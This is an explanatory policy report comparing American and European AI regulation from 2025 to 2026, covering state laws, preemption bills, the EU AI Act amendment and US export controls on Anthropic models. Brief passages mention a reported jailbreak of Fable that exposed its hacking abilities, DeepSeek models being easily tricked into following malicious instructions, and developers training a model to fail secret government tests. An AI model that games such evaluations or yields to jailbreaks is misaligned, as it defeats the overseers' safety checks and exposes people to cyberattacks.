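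There is a similar weakness in lending. When an algorithm discriminates, it usually does so through a neutral-looking rule that excludes one group more than others, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the federal government has largely stopped looking for these patterns, which no borrower can see from a single rejection. States can still enforce their own discrimination laws, and rejected borrowers still get reasons.

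Medical devices get much closer scrutiny. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. The system correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Later makers of similar products needed less evidence because they could show that theirs were substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's review is at least as demanding as much of what the AI Act requires, but it covers only medicine.

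Victims can sue when no regulator acts. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether the design was defective, so other developers learned that they could be sued but not what design would have been safe.

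Congress does sometimes fill a specific gap. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted AI law as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a complaint. It addresses one harm and does not regulate AI more broadly, much as advocates of waiting recommend. The tracker also lists dozens of bills that had not advanced past introduction, so Congress may be slow to fill a gap even after someone identifies it.

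### Voluntary standards and federal testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that cannot issue fines, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. A firm that sells credit scores, for example, would decide who is responsible for risk (govern), write down whom the score affects and how it could go wrong (map), compare error rates between groups (measure), and choose which problems to fix first (manage). Much of this resembles the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the framework is voluntary.

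State law can give the framework some legal force. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, a company accused of misusing AI can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. European companies get similar protection from following official standards. The framework is also open to political revision. The Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

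The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests the models themselves. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot make a developer hand over a model. It looks mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also examines foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions.

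The administration has since added more voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. Five Democratic senators have criticised the review's standards as opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October the White House and some of the leading AI companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation and mostly welcomes it, but finds that it leaves important questions unanswered.

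### What Biden required and what Trump removed

Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed few duties on developers, though it is often described as the American counterpart of the AI Act. The main duty was reporting, which Biden required under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and its safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

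The order did not require anyone to get approval before releasing a model or to fix any problems the tests found. Most of its other instructions went to federal agencies. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed his own, directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that hindered American AI leadership, and write what became the Action Plan. Trump's order placed no requirements on developers. The reporting duty ended, but voluntary testing at NIST continued. Companies training large models did see a real change, though a smaller one than either side suggested in speeches.

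### The states' rules

California passed the first state law aimed at frontier models, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and will apply from January 2027. It gives developers less time to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

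The lawmakers who wrote these laws do not think they are enough. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, they and the lawmaker who wrote Illinois's law asked companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development until safety research catches up.

Colorado tried to regulate uses of AI. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators postponed it, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. In May the legislature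 voted to replace it with a narrower law that drops the risk-management duties, so the original duties never took effect.

### The preemption dispute

Congress could stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. A compromise on a shorter ban then collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

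Trump turned to executive power in December with an order that gave several federal bodies a task each. Most of the tasks were due by 11 March 2026. In June, Jung, a lawyer at the pro-market group TechFreedom, checked their progress.

| Body | Task | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sue states whose AI laws are unconstitutional or conflict with federal law | Task force created in January; one success, in Colorado |
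| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and declare those states ineligible for some broadband money | Not published |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Waiting for the Commerce Department's list |
| FTC | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | Overdue |

Each tool has a legal weakness. The Justice Department can argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. The FTC's task rests on the theory that a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is forcing it to deceive people. A court does not have to accept that theory just because the FTC publishes it. Lawsuits also challenge only one law at a time, as Jung notes, and in Colorado the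 Justice Department relied on xAI to bring the case.

The order still had some effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's legislators to hold back, although the Commerce Department had not named any law. The administration also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. Nationwide, the number of state AI bills kept increasing.

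In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress, in a National Policy Framework, to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". About a week later, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other senators introduced a bill to repeal the December order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

### The Great American AI Act

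On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan attempt at a compromise in the House, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, apply their general laws and let victims sue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

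In return, the draft would create federal duties, many of them close to California's.

| | California | New York | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which the main duties start | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
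| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Twice a year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day |

CAISI would license the auditors and have a budget of $100 million a year, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules. The draft is therefore stricter than California's law in some respects for the largest developers. Trahan's staff describe the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text does not distinguish between federalising a state law and overriding it. California would also lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on marking AI-generated content.

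Few people liked the draft. NetChoice, an industry group that supported the effort overall, called the audits aggressive and worried about trade secrets. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Jung reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

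Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from adding duties for frontier developers on independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. California's training-data law would probably survive. The bill's preemption may last longer than the earlier bill's, however, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions no three-year limit.

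The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A company that defied such an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would treat catastrophic risk as reduced to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This principle is clearer than the AI Act's, which gives no such formula for the risk it calls acceptable. But an auditor would still have to weigh benefits such as cheaper software against a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands.

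Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the new bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

### The Senate's alternatives

Senators were working on their own plan. By mid-September, negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

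Schatz and Mark Warner of Virginia, both Democrats, had a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody knows how much support it had. Warner promised to keep trying.

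### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws forces companies to comply with fifty different sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from experience with other digital technologies that such patchworks are expensive and confusing, and that a federal AI law is worth having only if it overrides state laws. On this view, small companies suffer most because they have less revenue to cover the fixed costs of compliance.

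The argument is strongest for model training. A bank can follow Colorado's lending rules in Colorado and Utah's in Utah, but a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, and people in the other 49 states have no vote on it. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, add that AI is now central to national security and foreign relations, which makes it a job for Congress.

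The patchwork of state laws burdens companies less than the number of laws suggests, though. According to MultiState, most of the laws place no duties on companies that build or use AI. Some set up study committees, for example, and others deal with matters such as school curriculums. The laws on frontier models are also fairly similar, partly because New York revised its law to bring it closer to California's, so a developer that complies with one already meets much of what the other requires.

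State legislators also fear that Congress will override their laws and put little in their place. More than 200 of them, from both parties and 42 states, signed a letter against the June draft, which Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes. They warned that a ban on regulating "development" could apply to state laws on models trained with child abuse material, or on discrimination built into a hiring tool, and that companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover. The legislators seem to be right about training data, since a state law on what may go into it specifically regulates development. Trahan's office could answer that general laws would survive, but this would not be a general law.

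Many of the draft's critics would accept a federal law that sets a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to go further. That would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws of their own, but it would not give companies a single set of rules.

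The EU chose a single rulebook, and its member states gave up the freedom to add their own rules in exchange for a common law that imposes duties. The 2025 moratorium offered American states no such exchange. The FRONTIER Act offers one for catastrophic risk, but it contains no federal rules on discrimination in lending or chatbots for children and leaves those subjects to the states.

Whether any of these bills becomes law now depends on the new Congress and on Trump's veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, expects members to want heavier regulation than the president will sign, and hopes the veto will push them towards a light-touch law. The veto could also mean that no law passes, in which case the states would keep writing the rules.

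## Where each government has acted against its own philosophy

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models from the market. Four days later the European Parliament voted to let companies sell high-risk AI systems for at least another year without meeting the AI Act's main duties. Under their own philosophies, the Americans would have waited for harm before acting and the Europeans would have insisted on their rules.

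Neither government admitted it had changed its mind. The European Commission called its amendment a simplification, and Trump opened his June order on frontier models with a promise not to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Companies were supposed to have official technical standards to follow by then, but the standards did not exist. The standards bodies had missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025. Their committees work by consensus, and they had to turn phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy into requirements an engineer could check, for products as different as exam-marking software and border-control systems.

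Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems, and EU legislators blamed this delay too in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment. Without standards or authorities in place, a company would have had to guess what the law required before knowing who would judge its compliance.

The Commission, which wanted the changes, also estimated that its whole digital package would cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029. The AI amendment accounts for only part of that figure, because the package also covered data and cybersecurity law.

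Under the Commission's draft, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by final deadlines at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the final deadlines. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* notes that the Commission cannot change these dates. Companies can therefore plan for them, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another amendment.

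The negotiators failed to agree at their first attempt but reached a deal on 7 May. According to Linklaters, they spent much of their time on whether AI in industrial products should have lighter rules. The deal relaxed the rules for machinery but not for medical devices or toys. Parliament approved it by a large majority, though the French Socialists voted against it (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*).

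The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than they needed to, which left them worse off than companies that had bet on a delay.

### What else the amendment loosened

The postponement will affect some systems well beyond 2027. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the amendment's preamble, one unit on the market is enough to qualify. If a firm sells a bank the first copy of a credit-scoring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other banks for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems that only private companies use have no such deadline.

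How many systems escape this way will depend on how regulators interpret "significant". Most software companies update their products often, and a strict regulator could treat a retrained model as a new design. A lenient regulator would give companies a reason to leave old systems alone.

The rules for AI in machinery may loosen less than they appear to. AI in machines such as industrial robots no longer falls directly under most of the AI Act, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to identify AI Act duties that duplicate existing product law and limit them without lowering overall protection.

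The amendment also weakened a duty in force since February 2025. Companies that provide or use AI had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said the old duty burdened smaller companies and did not suit every kind of business.

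Medium-sized companies gained some of the relief that small ones already had. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new category of "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They may use simpler documentation, and some of their maximum fines are lower. For a breach of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, whereas larger companies face the higher figure. A company with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The maximum for a banned practice stays the same.

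Other changes are harder to classify. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data to look for bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and it also covers other AI systems and models, if the data are strictly necessary. Privacy campaigners regard this as a loss, but people worried about discrimination might welcome it.

Legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals, including one to drop the duty to register systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. Linklaters concludes that the Commission's changes were modest to begin with and that the negotiators weakened them.

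### What the amendment added

The law that postponed the EU's most demanding duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of other people without their consent. The ban took effect within five months, on 2 December 2026. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

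The amendment also gave the AI Office more power. The office is now the only regulator for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in its group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the law can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

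These additions make it hard to describe the amendment simply as deregulation. The EU relaxed some duties and delayed many more, but it kept the principle that providers should show their systems are safe before selling them. It departed from its philosophy mainly on timing, though the delay means an untested system could still reject a borrower in 2027.

### Objections to how the EU did it

The amendment had neither a full impact assessment nor the required public consultations, according to *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). It also changed rules that had not yet applied, so PISM considers it premature to judge how well they worked. PISM attributes the change partly to US pressure.

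The Commission did consult interested parties, and the amendment's preamble mentions them. But the complaint about the impact assessment is serious, because the Commission normally carries one out before it proposes a major law. A full assessment might have taken most of the time left before the August deadline, though this is a better reason for moving the dates than for rewriting definitions.

The objection about untried rules is also stronger against some changes than others. Legislators could tell that the standards were missing without anyone applying the high-risk duties, and the duty to train staff had been in force for over a year. But they narrowed the definition of a safety component without seeing any company apply the old one.

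PISM argues that the amendment deprived European companies of the predictable rules they had invested in. Those companies did lose something, but complying with unfinished standards in August 2026 would hardly have been predictable.

### From Mythos to the June order

The American departure began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was good at finding security flaws. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, warns that attackers can use such a model to shut down a hospital or freeze payments, although hospitals and banks can also use it to find and repair holes in their software.

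Existing law offers weak protection against that danger. Hacking is already a crime, but prosecuting the hacker does not reopen a hospital that an attack has shut down, and the hacker may live in a country that will not extradite suspects. Defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get the tool. Europe uses the same argument, that government should act before harm occurs, to justify rules protecting loan applicants.

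In May, Trump declined to sign a draft order that would have let the government examine models for 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, he worried that it would stifle innovation. Media reports credit David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March, with helping to stop it. Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had favoured letting developers voluntarily share new models with the government a few weeks before release. It objected to giving the government a regulatory choke point, which it predicted would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

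Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), government agencies design secret tests of a model's cyberattack and defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as its example of such partners.

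Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though they are often mistaken for a review before public release. It also points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before anyone else can use it. The order does not define a trusted partner either.

As written, the June order fitted the American philosophy fairly well. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service therefore saw it as broadly a continuation of the voluntary approach, and warned that it would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

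### The export controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The instruction covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The models returned on 1 July.

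The administration gave its reasons through unnamed officials. According to Transformer, one told the news site Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to hold back the models, without success. The official wanted Fable locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The immediate cause was apparently Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which officials feared would let anyone use Fable's hacking abilities.

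The fear was reasonable, but the government did not follow the procedure Trump had just ordered. The order's secret tests could not yet have existed. The Commerce Department also acted even though the order gave it only a consultative role in designing those tests, as the Brennan Center notes.

Some observers suspected that the export controls stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

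The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a grudge was the whole explanation. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had planned an unrestricted launch, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction as an answer to whether the government had singled Anthropic out. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

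The export controls also worked against a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad, which offered faster export licences to the companies he wanted to help. Foreign customers had just watched the US remove its best models overnight. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, who concluded that the officials making decisions no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme.

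### The secret framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read it by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government to publish it.

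The campaign group Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

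The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the framework rested on. Those answers seem much less likely to help an attacker.

In June the administration also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

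### Is this licensing?

Critics who agree on little else have called the American arrangement effectively a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that although no single step amounts to licensing, the government now decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI voluntarily agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but only after seeing what had happened to a competitor that refused a similar request.

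The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion. Its paper *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing", complains that nobody knows how to get a licence, and doubts that even the administration could name the safety measures that would satisfy it.

This last complaint suggests that the government's power may have been closer to a veto than to licensing. A driver who passes a known test receives a licence and can keep it unless the authorities find a reason to take it away. Anthropic had no test to pass in June, and OpenAI received permission for one launch without learning what the next would require.

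The critics' case is still incomplete. It rests on two companies and a few weeks in which officials were reacting to a new danger, and the published evidence does not show how officials have treated later models. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give his own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to his opponents. No evidence shows that this has happened, though secrecy would make it hard to detect.

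Many of these critics do not object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself had argued the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

### The legal authority

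The June order names no statute that would support compulsory licences, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make the review mandatory without one. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to license models. Legally, the contradiction is less stark, because the promise limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers.

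Export control was one of those powers. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can restrict the export of technology with military uses. Its rules treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export, which is why the directive applied to Anthropic's own staff. It is less clear that a chatbot user receives any technology. The user gets answers while the model stays on the company's computers, and the department had earlier advised that letting people use software over the internet does not count as exporting it.

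In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented. Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks, so courts had little time to settle whether the statute covers them.

The First Amendment could be another obstacle. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. When American governments license speech, courts expect clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge. Of these, the June arrangement offered at most a fairly prompt decision.

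### Criteria, appeal, speed and predictability

The American controls are more fairly compared with the AI Office's powers over a model than with the passing of an amendment, which is a different kind of act from withdrawing a product.

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The AI Act and the Code of Practice for models; standards for high-risk systems were late | None for the review of frontier models |
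| Appeal | A company can answer preliminary findings before a fine and challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice | The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court |
| Speed | About eight months to amend the law; the AI Office can restrict a model much sooner | Anthropic's models were off the market at once and returned after 19 days |
| Predictability | Fixed dates, which legislators have already moved once | Case-by-case decisions by officials |

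The US is weakest on letting companies appeal government decisions. The 2018 export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that applies to federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did successfully against the Defense Department, but a court challenge takes longer than the few weeks that matter commercially.

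The AI Office must publish any decision to fine a company whose AI systems it supervises, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The US can act faster, which is a real advantage when a model can break into hospital networks. EU officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they restrict its product. They can skip this step in an emergency, so the difference in speed may be smaller than it seems. But they would still have to state their legal grounds, which takes time to do well.

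The EU's rules are more predictable, though the amendment made them less so. A company selling hiring software knows its duties and its deadline, but may reasonably wonder whether the deadline will move again. American developers have to watch officials instead. By June the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director disagreed over who should lead, according to Axios, while the Commerce Secretary had signed the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI could ask these officials what they wanted, but a small developer that has never seen the seven-page framework cannot tell whether it applies to its next model.

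Each government has followed its philosophy more closely in what it wrote than in what it did. The AI Act still requires safety work before sale, and Trump's order still describes participation as voluntary. But when the standards were missing, EU legislators accepted the American argument that unclear duties burden companies for little benefit. After a model threatened computer networks, American officials accepted the European argument that lawsuits come too late for some harms.

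## The left in Europe: defend the Act, extend it or reject its premises

In June 2026 most social democratic and Green members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted to postpone rules that their groups had celebrated two years earlier. The left has three groups in the Parliament. Social democratic parties sit in the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Greens sit with regionalists in Greens/EFA, and The Left consists mainly of socialist and communist parties. The table compares the final vote on the AI Act in March 2024, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, with the Parliament's vote on the amendment.

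| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&D | 129 for, 0 against, 1 abstaining | 114 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
| Greens/EFA | 58 for, 6 against, 0 abstaining | 35 for, 2 against, 9 abstaining |
| The Left | 4 for, 21 against, 4 abstaining | 8 for, 31 against, 2 abstaining |

The Left mostly opposed the Act and then mostly opposed an amendment to loosen it. These positions are consistent if the Act was too weak to begin with. The Left's MEPs cast 31 of the 57 votes against the amendment. Most of the 174 abstentions came from groups on the right, which thought the amendment did not loosen the rules enough, according to Agence Europe.

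Even if every participating MEP from the three left groups had voted against the amendment, it would still have passed by 266 votes to 236, with all other votes unchanged. A no vote therefore carried little risk of bringing the high-risk rules into force before the standards were ready.

The French Socialists were the main exception in the S&D group. Szczepanski reports that they largely abstained on the amendment and then opposed the final deal. The roll call does not support the claim that they opposed the deal. Only four S&D members voted against it, and the group's French delegation has 13 seats. Only seven French MEPs of any party voted in favour, so most of the French Socialists probably abstained.

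### Defending a democratic achievement

Left-wing defenders of the Act see it as a law that elected politicians improved against the wishes of a powerful industry. The politician most closely associated with it is Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. In June 2021 Parliament's internal market committee made him rapporteur, the MEP who manages a bill and drafts Parliament's version. Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon recount in *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (2025) that he shared the job with Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal seen as his political counterweight, and that they had to work through thousands of amendments. Among other changes, Parliament's draft extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

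After the final vote, Benifei credited Parliament with banning unacceptable practices and protecting workers and citizens. His group claimed that its own members were the main reason the Act succeeded, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

The Greens made a similar case with more reservations. In a Greens/EFA statement on the day of the vote, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky said Europe did not want an "AI-wild west" and credited his group with helping to ban emotion recognition at work and in schools. He admitted the protections against facial recognition could have been stronger. His Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak promised that nobody would again be left without recourse against a computer, as parents had been in the Dutch benefits affair. She also said the largest models would have to be "fully tested" before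 entering the EU. Her wording makes the Act sound stricter than it is, since developers can do the testing themselves.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, thinks the defenders have misread the law. She called it a "deregulatory regulation" in *The AI Act*, a Social Europe article written days after negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. In her view, the Commission and national governments always wanted to help European AI companies while restricting them as little as possible. She quotes Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, calling it "a launch pad" for European start-ups and researchers.

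She also lists loopholes. One is the exception for systems that perform only a minor task, which lets some risky systems escape the high-risk duties. Another is that start-ups face lower maximum fines, so a large company might hand its riskiest projects to a start-up. This second loophole is probably smaller than it looks, because a company that sells a start-up's high-risk system under its own name counts as the provider and faces its own fines.

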